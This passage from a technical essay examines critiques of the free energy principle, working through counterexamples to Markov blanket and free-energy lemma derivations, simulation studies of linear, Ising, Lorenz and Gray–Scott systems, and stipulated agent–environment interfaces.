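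$$M_{uv} = (Q_{uu} - \Gamma_{uu})\,\Pi_{uv}$$

The matrix in brackets is always invertible, so $M_{uv}$ is zero exactly when $\Pi_{uv}$ is zero. Because $\Pi$ is symmetric, if $v$ does not drive $u$, then $u$ cannot drive $v$ either.

The coupling condition says that internal states do not drive sensory states, so sensory states cannot drive internal ones. It also says that external states do not drive active states, so active states cannot drive external ones. What remains is a chain:

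$$\eta \rightleftarrows s \rightleftarrows a \rightleftarrows \mu$$

In the bacterium, sugar would still affect the receptors, but the receptors could affect the chemistry inside only through the flagella, and the flagella could affect the surroundings only through the receptors. Biehl and colleagues reasonably question whether $s$ and $a$ still deserve the names "sensory" and "active".

Friston and colleagues treat the chain as a special case that may be very common in systems with short-range coupling. Their example is a cell whose surface lies over a layer of actin filaments, part of the cytoskeleton. The surface shields the filaments from the outside, and the filaments shield the surface from the interior. That is plausible for a stack of layers, but a bacterium's flagella stick out into the water, so the cell surface doesn't shield them from the outside.

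### A loop that breaks the lemma

Perhaps the answer is to keep the circulation and simply require both conditions, as the reply proposes. Biehl and colleagues show that this is not enough. Even when both conditions hold, the 2013 equations for the internal and active states can be wrong, and so can the free energy lemma. The loop below is invented, and simpler than their examples, but it has the same defect:

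$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\eta &= -3\eta - 2a + \text{noise} \\
\dot s &= -3s - 2\eta + \text{noise} \\
\dot\mu &= -3\mu - 2s + \text{noise} \\
\dot a &= -3a - 2\mu + \text{noise}
\end{aligned}$$

This is the usual picture of an agent. Sugar affects the receptor, the receptor affects the chemistry, the chemistry affects the flagella, and the flagella affect how much sugar there is around the cell. With $\Gamma$ again equal to the identity, the surprisal is

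$$\Im = \tfrac32(\eta^2 + s^2 + a^2 + \mu^2) + \eta s + s\mu + \mu a + a\eta + \text{constant}$$

No term contains both $\eta$ and $\mu$, so the blanket condition holds, and the coupling condition plainly does too. (The equal strengths matter. In Heins and Da Costa's formula, the contributions of $s$ and $a$ are $1/3 \times 1$ and $-1/3 \times 1$, which cancel. If the four links differ in strength, the cancellation generally fails.)

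According to the 2013 equations, the internal state should move down its own gradient of surprisal:

$$-\frac{\partial\Im}{\partial\mu} = -3\mu - s - a$$

The internal state's actual motion is $-3\mu - 2s$. The formula has the flagella driving the chemistry directly, which doesn't happen in the loop, and it halves the receptor's effect. The two differ because the 2013 equations leave out circulation between the internal state and the two blanket states.

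Free energy might seem to offer a way out, because it adds a divergence term to surprisal and the belief in that term is ours to choose. Taken at face value, the lemma requires only that *some* belief $q_\mu(\eta)$ makes the equations work. In the loop, that free energy would have to satisfy

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\mu} = 3\mu + 2s, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = 3a + 2\mu$$

The derivative of the first expression with respect to $a$ is 0, and the derivative of the second with respect to $\mu$ is 2. The two must be equal for any smooth function, so no such $F$ exists, whatever the belief.

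Friston's 2019 equations are more general than those of 2013, but Biehl and colleagues find that the lemma fails under them too. If we allow circulation between $a$ and $\mu$ in the loop, a suitable $F$ exists only if $Q_{\mu a} = 1/3$, and the divergence term must then contain $0.8s\mu - 0.1a\mu$. But the posterior for sugar in this loop is centred on $-(s+a)/3$, so the divergence from it can depend on $s$ and $a$ only through their sum, and no belief can produce the required term.

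### The form assumed in the reply

Friston and colleagues reply that such examples fall outside the form of motion they have in mind. They allow circulation between external and sensory states, and between active and internal states, but not between the two pairs. They also assume that external and active states are independent given the other states, and that the same is true of sensory and internal states.

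If $Q$ and $\Gamma$ are constant, the coupling condition and the ban on circulation between the pairs are together enough to produce a blanket. The active and internal states then descend surprisal, apart from some circulation between the two groups. Heins and Da Costa extend the result to many nonlinear systems, provided that the circulation between any two states depends only on those two states. They think short-range interactions may often have this property, but leave checking this to future work.

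The form is also more general than the chain, because it lets sensory states drive internal ones directly:

$$M_{\mu s} = Q_{\mu a}\Pi_{as}$$

This influence exists only if internal and active states circulate. Friston and colleagues expect such circulation to be widespread in animals with brains, and mention the pattern generators behind breathing and vocal sounds.

The preprint of *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* called the form "most general or canonical" and listed the circular flow of the loop among the "interesting exceptions". In the open peer review, a referee asked what the form was the most general with respect to. The published version no longer makes the claim and describes the exceptions as "interesting examples" of other possible structures.

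The reply therefore gives two different descriptions of where the principle applies. If it applies wherever the coupling and blanket conditions both hold, then it applies to the loop, where the lemma is false. If it applies only to systems of the assumed form, the loop is not a counterexample, but the principle then excludes a very ordinary circuit of perception and action.

This form also creates a problem for inference. Heins and Da Costa confirm that it requires $\Pi_{\eta a}$ and $\Pi_{s\mu}$ to both be zero. Given the blanket, the expected external state then depends only on the sensory states, and the expected internal state depends only on the active states. If the receptor is bound on one occasion and unbound on another, but the flagella are in the same state both times, the expected amount of sugar differs while the expected internal chemistry is the same.

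This rules out a synchronisation map from the expected internal state to the expected external state, unless the sensory states carry no information about the external states.

The loop, by contrast, has such a map. Its expected internal and external states are both $-(s+a)/3$, so the map is $\sigma(\mu) = \mu$. The loop has the encoding but not the descent on surprisal, while the reverse is true of systems of the assumed form.

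This doesn't contradict the theorems in Da Costa and colleagues, which require neither the coupling condition nor the form assumed in the reply. In their treatment of dynamics, Da Costa and colleagues assume that a synchronisation map exists, and *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* does the same. But a defender of the principle cannot take the equations of motion from the reply and the beliefs from the theorems and expect both to hold for the same bacterium.

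### A zero gradient with a wrong belief

The argument's next move, from a vanishing gradient to equality between belief and posterior, fails even within the reply's preferred form. Consider a chain with

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\eta &= -2\eta - s + \text{noise}, & \dot s &= -\eta - 2s - a + \text{noise}, \\
\dot a &= -s - 2a - \mu + \text{noise}, & \dot\mu &= -a - 2\mu + \text{noise}
\end{aligned}$$

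and $\Gamma$ equal to the identity. It has no solenoidal flow, and it satisfies every condition so far. Given the blanket and internal states, the posterior for $\eta$ is a bell curve centred on $-s/2$ with variance $1/2$.

Now give the bacterium a belief that never changes, a bell curve with the same variance but always centred on 10. Its divergence from the posterior is

$$\mathrm{KL} = (10 + s/2)^2$$

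When $s$ is zero, that is 100 nats, so the belief is very inaccurate. But neither $a$ nor $\mu$ appears in the expression, so its gradients with respect to both are zero. Free energy and surprisal therefore have the same gradients with respect to $a$ and $\mu$, and the active and internal states descend free energy exactly. The lemma holds even though the bacterium is wrong about the sugar almost all the time.

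In this chain, the lemma holds exactly only for beliefs whose mean never changes. If the mean moved with $\mu$, the divergence would contain a term equal to $s$ times the mean, so its gradient with respect to $\mu$ would vary with $s$ and could not be zero everywhere.

Biehl and colleagues also use a chain for their counterexample here, and they point out that the divergence has no upper limit. In their abstract they state that the lemma, where it holds, implies that belief and posterior are equal, but in the body they argue otherwise, and the chain supports the body. Their chain has the form assumed in the reply, so Friston and colleagues need a different answer.

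They accept that the divergence can be large, but reply that its size does not matter. If free energy exceeds surprisal by the same constant $c$ everywhere, both have the same gradients, so the system moves in the same way however large $c$ is. They also concede that nothing guarantees that the divergence is constant.

They then offer two readings. The first stipulates that the belief *is* the posterior, which makes the inference exact but does not specify how internal states encode the belief. The second chooses a particular family of beliefs, such as Gaussians, which makes the inference only approximate. On their account, the principle claims that we can always read systems settling into a steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that these systems minimise variational free energy.

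The point about the constant is correct for motion, but for inference the size of the divergence matters, because it measures how wrong the belief is. The mercury in a thermometer whose scale reads 50 degrees too high rises and falls just as it does in an accurate one.

If the height of the mercury varies with the temperature, an observer can redraw the scale to match, and a defender could say that the scale belongs to the observer anyway. But then the observer supplies the belief, and the physics only has to produce a height from which the temperature can be recovered. In the chain, no redrawn scale would make the expected internal state match the posterior, because the expected internal state depends only on $a$ and the posterior depends only on $s$.

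The published reply uses a mercury thermometer as its own example. The air temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, the mercury's volume is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Friston and colleagues argue that anyone who knows the volume learns nothing more about the height from the air temperature, so the blanket condition holds.

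This works if the height follows the volume instantly and exactly, but then the internal state has no noise of its own, and the derivation assumes noise on every variable. If each stage instead follows the previous one with a slight lag and some noise, with equal rates and noise throughout, the correlation between air temperature and height, given the other two, is about $-0.01$. That is small enough for an engineer to ignore, but a one-way series of influences still doesn't have the form the reply assumes, which requires $s$ and $a$ to drive each other or not interact at all.

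One referee, a theoretical physicist, repeatedly asked for a simple system worked through with equations. The thermometer example had none, and the referee recommended against publication in all three rounds. Another referee, who liked the principle, complained that the first draft answered only a few of the critics' points and gave no conditions under which the lemma would hold. The revisions largely satisfied this referee, who still worried that readers might think Friston and colleagues had picked the easier points. Friston and colleagues had explained that the 2013 arguments were eight years old and that they wanted to address what still mattered to the field.

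They also set aside the critics' observation about generalised coordinates as a repetition of earlier points. These coordinates describe a state by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on. A 2014 version of the theory that used them had already dropped the claims about vanishing gradients and equality. Biehl and colleagues observe that that version's proof implicitly sets the belief equal to the posterior.

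### Beliefs carried by an average

Friston and colleagues also reply that the critics looked at the internal state at a given moment, whereas the belief belongs to the *expected* internal state given the blanket. They discount some of the objections for this reason, though they accept that the critics were working from the heuristic arguments of 2013.

Biehl and colleagues had already treated the 2019 version separately. They do not claim that their counterexamples refute it. But they note that the expected internal state, $\boldsymbol\mu(b)$, is a function of the blanket. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, says that no function of a variable can carry more information about something else than the variable itself does:

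$$I(\eta; \boldsymbol\mu(b)) \le I(\eta; b)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The blanket therefore carries at least as much information about the sugar as the supposed belief does.

The numbers for Da Costa and colleagues' three-variable example show how much difference the averaging makes.

| Variable | Information about the external state (nats) |
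|---|---|
| Blanket state | 0.203 |
| Expected internal state | 0.203 |
| Actual internal state | 0.059 |

The expected internal state is $-0.5b$, a constant multiple of the blanket state $b$, so it carries the same information as the blanket. The actual internal state, the only one physically present in the cell, carries less than a third as much.

The inequality alone is not a serious problem for the inference claim. No method of inference can extract more information from data than the data contain. A brain, for example, can't get more information about the world from a single retinal image than the image contains. Inference is useful because it puts that information into a form that can guide action.

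Nothing in the cell has to calculate $\boldsymbol\mu(b)$, which weakens the claim. The modeller calculates it by averaging over many occasions with the same blanket state. A real cell might also use its internal states to remember earlier receptor readings, which is a good reason to have internal states at all. But under the blanket condition, such a memory would add no information about the present sugar beyond what is in the current blanket state.

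Friston and colleagues do not mention the data-processing objection in the main text of their reply. The closest they come is a comparison with neuroscience, where researchers average a brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus. They say that the interpretation as inference likewise emerges only on average, and call this "unremarkable". Averaging is a good way to find a weak signal in noisy recordings, but researchers do not usually suppose that the brain has access to the average when it responds to a single stimulus.

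Using the average also doesn't make the loop's equations of motion a simple descent on surprisal. At the expected internal state, $\mu = -(s+a)/3$, the gradient of surprisal with respect to $\mu$ is zero, so simple descent would leave $\mu$ unchanged. Under the loop's equation, $\mu$ changes at the rate $a - s$.

### Which steps stand

The table covers the state-based argument for systems with constant $Q$ and $\Gamma$. The conditions in the middle column are sufficient but not always necessary.

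| Step | Holds if | Fails in |
|---|---|---|
| The steady-state density determines the motion, up to circulation | The system has a steady state, and its noise is Gaussian and has no memory | – |
| The coupling condition yields a blanket | No circulation links external or sensory states to active or internal ones | The critics' four-variable system |
| Internal and active states descend surprisal | The same restriction on circulation holds, along with the coupling condition | The loop |
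| They descend free energy for some belief | The same two conditions hold, though a belief that never changes may suffice | The loop |
| The belief equals the posterior | The modeller stipulates it, or a synchronisation map exists and the belief belongs to the expected internal state | The chain, with a fixed belief |

Friston's later argument about whole paths avoids the first of these failures. If the distribution of starting values in the critics' four-variable system factorises, the leftover correlation of 0.15 disappears when we condition on the blanket's full history instead of only its present state.

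## Do real and simulated systems have Markov blankets?

In a steady state, the coupling condition yields a blanket only if circulation between the groups of states is restricted. Researchers have looked for blankets in linear equations that they can solve on paper, in small simulations, and most recently in a chemical model whose spots grow, divide and die. These are all models, and none of the tests used measurements from living cells.

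### Weakly coupled linear systems

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied about the simplest systems that can have a loop of perception and action. Every variable decays towards its average at the same rate, every variable has the same amount of noise, and the links between variables are weak. The matrix of the equations of motion is then $M = -I + C$, where $C$ contains the links. They imposed the coupling condition and expanded the precision matrix in powers of $C$. With $\Gamma$ equal to the identity, the entry that must vanish for a blanket is

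$$\Pi_{\eta\mu} = -\tfrac14\left(C_{\eta s}C_{\mu s}^{\mathsf T} + C_{\eta a}C_{\mu a}^{\mathsf T}\right) + \text{smaller terms}$$

Here $C_{\eta s}$ is the effect of sensory states on external states, and $C_{\mu s}$ is their effect on internal states. The first product is therefore nonzero when the same sensory state drives both external and internal states, and the second is nonzero when the same active state drives both. Both kinds of leak come from the blanket's recent past, as in the critics' four-variable system.

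Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the theory's requirements hold only in a "very narrow space of parameters". They don't give the percentage of the parameter space, but for exact blankets it would be zero, at least if all the permitted links are present. With one variable in each group, the formula puts one condition on four numbers, and numbers drawn at random from a continuous range almost never satisfy it.

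The size of the leak is more useful to know. If every permitted link has the same small strength $c$, the expansions give a correlation between inside and outside of about $1.5c^2$ overall and $0.5c^2$ given the blanket. Weakening the links shrinks both correlations in proportion, so about a third of the overall correlation remains given the blanket, however weak the links are.

The largest term vanishes if sensory states drive only the inside and active states drive only the outside, as seems to happen in an ordinary agent, for example in the loop of sugar, receptor, chemistry and flagella. But to a first approximation $Q = \tfrac12(C - C^{\mathsf T})$, so every one-way link between groups creates circulation between them, and the free energy lemma assumes there is none. Removing the circulation leaves only the chain that Biehl and colleagues derived, with equally strong links in both directions.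 Aguilera and colleagues doubt that living things are so symmetrical, because asymmetric exchanges of matter and energy help keep a cell's inside different from its outside.

By contrast, they find a synchronisation map in many linear systems, with or without a blanket, so its existence is not evidence of a boundary.

### Average flow and the flow of averages

Another of their objections would apply even to a system with a perfect blanket. Friston's marginal flow lemma concerns an average flow: over all the moments when the blanket is in state $b$, how fast is the external state changing on average? But if internal states are to track external ones, we need to know how the *expected* external state changes as the blanket changes. Aguilera and colleagues argue that parts of the literature treat these two rates as equal, and they give a small example in which they differ:

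$$\dot\eta = -\eta + 1.2b + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot b = -\eta - b + \text{noise}$$

With $\Gamma$ equal to the identity, $b$ has variance $21/22$ and its covariance with $\eta$ is $1/22$. (The paper swaps the printed variances of $\eta$ and $b$.) The expected external state is therefore $b/21$, or about $0.048b$.

Averaged over all the moments when $b = 1$, the flow of $\eta$ is $-0.048 + 1.2 \approx 1.15$, so $\eta$ is rising. Meanwhile $b$ is falling at an average rate of 1.048, so the expected external state, $b/21$, is falling at a rate of about 0.05. The average flow of $\eta$ therefore has the opposite sign to the rate of change of the expected external state, and is about 23 times as large. The system spirals in towards zero, but anyone who looked only at the average flow of $\eta$ for a fixed $b$ would think that $\eta$ was moving away from zero.

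In the weakly coupled systems, the two rates agree to a first approximation only if there is no noise and the blanket does not drive the external states, which means the agent can observe those states but not act on them. Aguilera and colleagues also simulated a chain with two internal, two external, one sensory and one active variable. When they moved the external state according to the average flow, it drifted like a random walk, but the true expected state did not.

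In the two-variable example, the average flow is misleading, which weakens the possible defence that the inference appears only on average. Sakthivadivel accepted that the derivations in this critique were "largely correct" but denied that they were fatal.

### Small nonlinear systems

Friston replied that living systems are not linear. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, therefore tested two nonlinear systems. One of the team, Conor Heins, has also co-written defences of the principle. Their measure was the conditional mutual information

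$$I(\eta; \mu \mid b)$$

which is the average amount, in nats, that the internal state adds to what the blanket already reveals about the external state. It is zero exactly when the blanket condition holds. For the four-variable counterexample with its leftover correlation of 0.15, it is about 0.012 nats.

Aguilera and colleagues first examined a pair of chaotic Lorenz systems, each with three variables, joined through one variable on each side. Friston and his collaborators had found a blanket there by approximating the density with a Gaussian, though they never claimed that the true density had one. Aguilera and colleagues estimated the true density from ten million simulated trajectories. The conditional mutual information was clearly above zero when the halves were coupled and near zero when they were not. The comparison matters because their histogram had 25 bins for each of six variables,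 or about 244 million cells, and having so few trajectories per cell can create apparent dependence by chance.

The other system, a kinetic Ising model, avoids this problem because its probabilities can be calculated exactly. It is a network of six switches, each either up or down, with the sparse links that the coupling condition requires. At each step one switch is updated at random, with odds that depend on the switches that influence it. If every pair of linked switches influences each other equally, the system reaches equilibrium and has an exact blanket. Aguilera and colleagues then made the influences unequal, in 10,000 random configurations for each setting, and the blanket failed. The leak tended to grow with entropy production, a measure of how different the system would look if a film of it were run backwards. In the earlier coffee and cream example, only the stirred cup has entropy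 production.

This poses a difficulty for the principle, since a living cell is far from equilibrium. But Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that a result from six switches may not apply to a cell.

### Do larger systems come closer?

Ramstead and colleagues take the linear results to be specific to small systems, and hold that blankets are ubiquitous in large ones. But the formula for $\Pi_{\eta\mu}$ does not depend on size. With more variables, $C_{\eta s}$ and the other terms become larger matrices, and a blanket variable that drives variables on both sides can still cause a leak. If large systems leak less, it must be because such blanket variables are rarer in them or because their effects cancel.

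*Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2021) proposed the sparse coupling conjecture. As Heins and Da Costa state it, the conjecture is roughly that, in a generic class of systems, if at least one of two variables does not drive the other, the two are independent given all the rest. The restriction to generic systems matters, because the critics' four-variable system violates the rule. So does the loop, where the flagella drive the sugar without being driven by it and the two remain dependent. Heins and Da Costa verify the conjecture for systems of the form that Friston assumed in his reply, provided that circulation is local. In that form, the rule also makes sensory and internal states independent given the rest, which is what ruled out a useful synchronisation map.

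Their argument about size starts from their exact formula, in which the leftover dependence between an external variable and an internal one is a sum of products. Each product is the circulation between the external variable and some third variable, multiplied by the dependence between that third variable and the internal one. If both kinds of connection are sparse, most products are zero, and the probability that the whole sum is zero approaches one as the number of variables grows.

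That is true for any given pair, but a blanket requires it to be true for every pair at once. Suppose each external variable circulates with three others and each internal variable depends on three others, all chosen at random.

| Variables in total | Internal | External | Share of pairs with a leak | Expected number of leaking pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 8.8% | 71 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 0.9% | 719 |

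The share falls tenfold while the number of leaks rises tenfold. The connections in a real membrane are also not random. An external and an internal variable at the same patch are likely to be connected to the same blanket variables, and adding more variables elsewhere does not separate them. Heins and Da Costa leave open whether real systems are sparse in the way their argument needs, and they generally agree with the critics that missing links do not imply a blanket.

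In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) seeks a weaker, more general result. The paper uses asymptotic arguments and the adiabatic theorem (a result about systems whose conditions change slowly) to show that, in high dimensions, a large system and the environment it is embedded in will typically influence each other in a controlled way that is "not strictly sparse". This is the proof behind Ramstead's soft blankets, whose blanket index tends to zero as systems grow. Ramstead and colleagues overstate the result when they present it as showing that large, sparsely coupled systems have Markov blankets "defined in the usual way".

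### When is an approximate blanket enough?

The inference claim may need only an approximate blanket. The conditional mutual information is also the average divergence between the best belief about the outside given the blanket alone and the best belief given both the blanket and the interior. If it is 0.012 nats, the first belief is almost as good as the second, and requiring exactly zero would be too strict.

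But many small leaks can add up. A system might have 100 internal variables, each with its own independent noise and a leftover correlation of 0.1 with the amount of sugar outside. Each variable alone would explain 1 per cent of the variance in sugar that remains once the blanket is known, but together they would explain about half of it. To support the inference claim, an index would therefore have to limit the leak between the whole interior and the whole exterior, not just shrink for each pair of variables.

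A leak in the blanket is not necessarily bad for the bacterium, either. A cell can violate the blanket condition because its chemistry retains a record of earlier receptor readings, and it seems odd to treat that as evidence that the cell is not an agent.

### Boundaries that move

All of these systems have a fixed list of blanket variables. A flame has no such list because its gas is constantly replaced, and a cell also replaces its molecules, though more slowly. Polynomial interfaces let the possible inputs change, but the modeller still has to specify how they change. If the state of the world determines which variables form the boundary, it is not obvious what conditional independence means. In a discussion of *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggests defining new variables by their role. "The concentration at whatever is now the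 membrane" is a single fixed variable, although the molecules change.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead (2025) try to find such roles automatically. Their algorithm takes a partial record of the behaviour of many small elements over time and labels each element at each moment as internal, boundary or environment. The labels can change, so a water molecule could pass from environment to boundary to interior as it crosses a membrane. The algorithm also infers a few large-scale variables that summarise what the elements are doing, and rules for how those variables change.

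The labels and the rules depend on each other, so the algorithm uses its current rules to infer the labels and the large-scale variables, uses those to improve the rules, and repeats. Because the method is Bayesian, it favours partitions that make the overall dynamics simple.

Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labels the parts of Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging balls), a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor and a simulated cell. The fuse is the most relevant to the dispute about flames, because its boundary travels through stationary material, but people already know what the parts of a fuse are. Beck and Ramstead want the partitions to agree largely with human intuition, so these examples show that the method can recover boundaries we would have drawn anyway, but not that it finds the right boundary where people disagree.

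The method answers one complaint, that the experimenter has to pick the internal states before looking for the blanket. But the modeller still has to choose which elements to record and what kinds of large-scale rule to consider. The model also assumes a blanket, because it does not allow internal and environmental variables to drive each other directly. The algorithm therefore looks for the best partition that has a blanket. Testing whether the data contain a blanket at all would require comparing this model with one that permits direct links.

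Beck and Ramstead also acknowledge that systems with the right couplings "do not generally result in steady state distributions that also have blanket structure", and they rely on blankets over paths instead. Ramstead had earlier claimed, as lead author, that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, but by 2025 his view of steady states was close to that of his critics.

### Self-replicating spots

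Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested a system that looks much more like a population of organisms. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that spread out and react on a surface:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D_u\nabla^2 u - uv^2 + F(1-u), \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = D_v\nabla^2 v + uv^2 - (F+k)v$$

The substrate $u$ is fed in at rate $F$. The activator $v$ consumes it to make more of itself, and decays. With suitable settings, $v$ gathers into round spots that grow, stretch and split in two. Crowded spots compete for substrate and die. Because all the interactions are local, these spots should have blankets if Friston's argument from short-range forces is right.

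Pearson simulated the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where a spot has a radius of about 20 pixels, and used an image-processing method to find each spot's edge. The interior state was the average of $v$ in the spot's core, and the exterior state was the average of $v$ in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside the edge. He used the net flow of each chemical across the edge as the blanket.

In a linear test on 96,315 observations of spots, the correlation between interior and exterior was −0.24, and −0.19 after conditioning on the flows. The squared correlation fell by 38 per cent, and by 38 to 40 per cent in three further sets of runs (2,500 runs in all). In the weakly coupled linear system with equal links, conditioning on the blanket reduces the squared correlation by 89 per cent.

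The nonlinear test was worse for the blanket.

| Conditioning on | Dependence between interior and exterior (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of both chemicals across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentration of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 |

Knowing the flows made the interior and exterior *more* dependent in all 20 random subsamples. Pearson attributes this to the same effect that put the toxin into the sugar's blanket. A diffusive flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so it is an effect of both. If the flow is proportional to inside minus outside and we know the difference is 2, then an inside value of 5 means an outside value of 3, and 6 means 4. Knowing the concentration at the edge avoids this problem, but it removes only about a fifth of the dependence.

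He checked whether crowding, a spot's size or its stage of life could explain the result, and none did. When he drew the edges by a different method, the linear correlation ranged from −0.26 to −0.07 depending on how he treated touching spots, so the strength of that correlation is uncertain. The nonlinear dependence still rose, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

Pearson then asked how thick a blanket would have to be. He conditioned on the flows together with a summary of both chemicals in a band around the spot, and measured the dependence between the interior and the field beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for disks of equal size that contained no spot.

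| Remaining dependence (nats) | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

(Negative values are estimation noise.) A band about one spot radius thick works almost perfectly as a blanket. This fits the linear results, where a leak came from blanket variables that drove both sides. Few points in a thick band are close enough to both sides to do that. But the empty disks also have blankets, and theirs are thinner. Pearson concludes that thick blankets exist here because diffusion is local, and that having one does not distinguish an organism from any other patch of the surface.

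This supports half of Friston's 2013 argument. Short-range interactions do seem to make remote states nearly independent, conditional on enough of the states between them. But they do so everywhere, so we cannot use the resulting blankets to locate the organisms.

Pearson tested a few candidate blankets, in one version of one model and at single instants, and he does not claim that the spots have no thin blanket. His equations also omit the noise that Friston's derivation requires. A test over paths could well give a different result, because the complete history of the flow at every point of the edge, together with the starting state, would determine what happens inside. The net flow at one moment contains much less information.

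Pearson also fitted a generative model to the spots and calculated their variational free energy through 689 divisions. The free energy rose as a spot approached division and dropped afterwards, as he had originally expected of an organism that minimises free energy. A much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. Pearson does not regard the match as evidence of inference, because a flexible enough model would fit almost any smooth system this way.

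## Do stipulated interfaces escape the critiques?

Biehl and colleagues aimed their objections at papers that try to show how agents emerge within a given random process. They say the objections do not affect approaches in which an agent that minimises free energy is "assumed a priori". This seems right, because a modeller who writes down an agent does not need to derive it, so a missing step in someone else's derivation does not affect the model.

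*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) assumes an agent. The environment's state produces a sensor value, which the agent's memory incorporates. The memory then determines the probability of each action, and the action influences the environment's next state. Specifying an agent means choosing how its memory starts, how it changes and how it produces actions. These choices don't have to be derived from a larger system's equations of motion, so the counterexamples about circulation do not apply.

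Smithe's agents also seem to qualify for the exemption, but it covers agents that are assumed to minimise free energy, and his definition of an agent leaves the minimising to the modeller. The table compares his approach with each of the main critiques.

| What the critique attacks | Does the interface approach need it? | How the difficulty returns |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the motion in terms of a steady-state density | No, the modeller writes the motion directly | The machine's state must include everything that affects its next step |
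| Getting a blanket from the coupling condition | No | Inside and outside can share information that the current signals lack |
| Banning circulation, which turns sensing and acting into a chain | No, inputs can affect the inside directly | It does not return |
| The free energy lemma | No | A controller lowers free energy only if the modeller makes it do so |
| Inferring a correct belief from a zero gradient | No | An update of the right type can be wrong by any amount |
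| Attaching the belief to an average internal state | No, the controller's current state is the belief | Someone has to say which physical state of a cell is the belief |
| Assuming that real systems have blankets | No | A real system may be affected in ways that the interface omits |
| Treating the boundary as a discovery | No, the modeller declares it | It returns in full if someone claims that a real cell has the interface |

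Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer object instead that the free-energy literature confuses Markov blankets with the way an operationally closed system (a network of processes that sustain one another) sets itself apart from its surroundings. An interface doesn't answer this objection, because a cell produces neither the modeller's list of signals nor a pattern of conditional independence.

### The interface as a coupling condition

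Suppose that an environment and an agent are both Moore machines with random updates, and each receives the other's output. Let $s$ be the part of the environment's state that it outputs and $\eta$ the rest. Similarly, let $a$ be the part of the agent's state that it outputs and $\mu$ the rest. With a prime for the next step, the rules are

$$(\eta', s') \text{ depends on } (\eta, s, a), \qquad (\mu', a') \text{ depends on } (\mu, a, s)$$

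and each machine has its own noise. This is the coupling condition in discrete time. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, write down the same four updates as a discrete version of the free-energy equations.

In the free-energy derivation, the coupling condition is a claim about existing equations and might be false, whereas an explicit interface allows only equations that satisfy it. If a thermostat's interface has only a thermometer reading as input, the model cannot include any other effect of the room on the thermostat's chip. If a real chip also runs slowly in a hot room, the model is still well formed but wrong about that chip.

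Nothing so far involves a steady-state density, so we have no reason to expect the blanket condition to hold.

### A shared bit

Here is a small invented example in which it fails completely. At each step, the environment tosses a fair coin and displays the result as $s$. It also stores the previous result as $\eta$. The agent copies whatever it sees into its memory $\mu$, and its output $a$ is always 0:

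$$\eta' = s, \qquad s' = \text{a fair coin}, \qquad \mu' = s, \qquad a' = 0$$

One run might go like this.

| Step | $\eta$ | $s$ | $\mu$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After one step, $\eta$ and $\mu$ are always equal, whatever their starting values. From the second step on, their common value is a fair coin toss, and the current $s$ is a new, independent toss. The system then has four possible joint states, each with probability 1/4, and these probabilities are its steady-state density because they no longer change.

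Given $s = 1$ and $a = 0$, the probability that $\eta$ and $\mu$ are both 1 is 1/2. If they were independent given the signals, it would be 1/4. The conditional mutual information is

$$I(\eta; \mu \mid s, a) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

or one bit, the most that two binary variables can share. In the critics' four-variable system, it was only about 0.012 nats. The coupling condition holds exactly in both.

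The shared bit also makes the agent's memory useful. The memory matches $\eta$ exactly, while an observer who sees only the current signals can do no better than guess. Later versions of the free-energy argument attach the belief to the average internal state, but this average is 1/2 whether $s$ is 0 or 1, so it carries no information about $\eta$.

Rosas and colleagues give a general version of this point. If the blanket condition holds, the data-processing inequality implies

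$$I(\mu; \eta) \le I(\mu; s, a)$$

so the internal states cannot have more information about the outside than they have about the current blanket. In the coin example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. Rosas and colleagues observe that the blanket condition therefore rules out old memories that the agent keeps but that no present sensation causes and that cause no present action. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, one of the commentaries on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, conclude that there is rarely a reason to expect independence given the current signals, and often a reason to expect the opposite.

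Friston's school had already replied to the worry about memory. In *Memory and Markov Blankets* (2021), Parr, Da Costa and colleagues argue that an observation temporarily moves a system away from its steady state, and that internal states can retain a memory of external states until the system returns. They simulated a system with one external, one blanket and one internal variable 512 times from the same starting point, and also calculated how its probability density changed. The internal and external variables became dependent given the current blanket state, and this dependence then faded.

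This is correct for a system whose steady-state density has a blanket, but in the coin example the dependence is part of the steady state, and each toss renews it. The temporary dependence is also of limited use to an agent, because it appears only when we condition on an earlier state of the system, and an agent knows about earlier states only through its present internal state. On average over the steady state, that internal state adds no information about the outside beyond what the current blanket carries.

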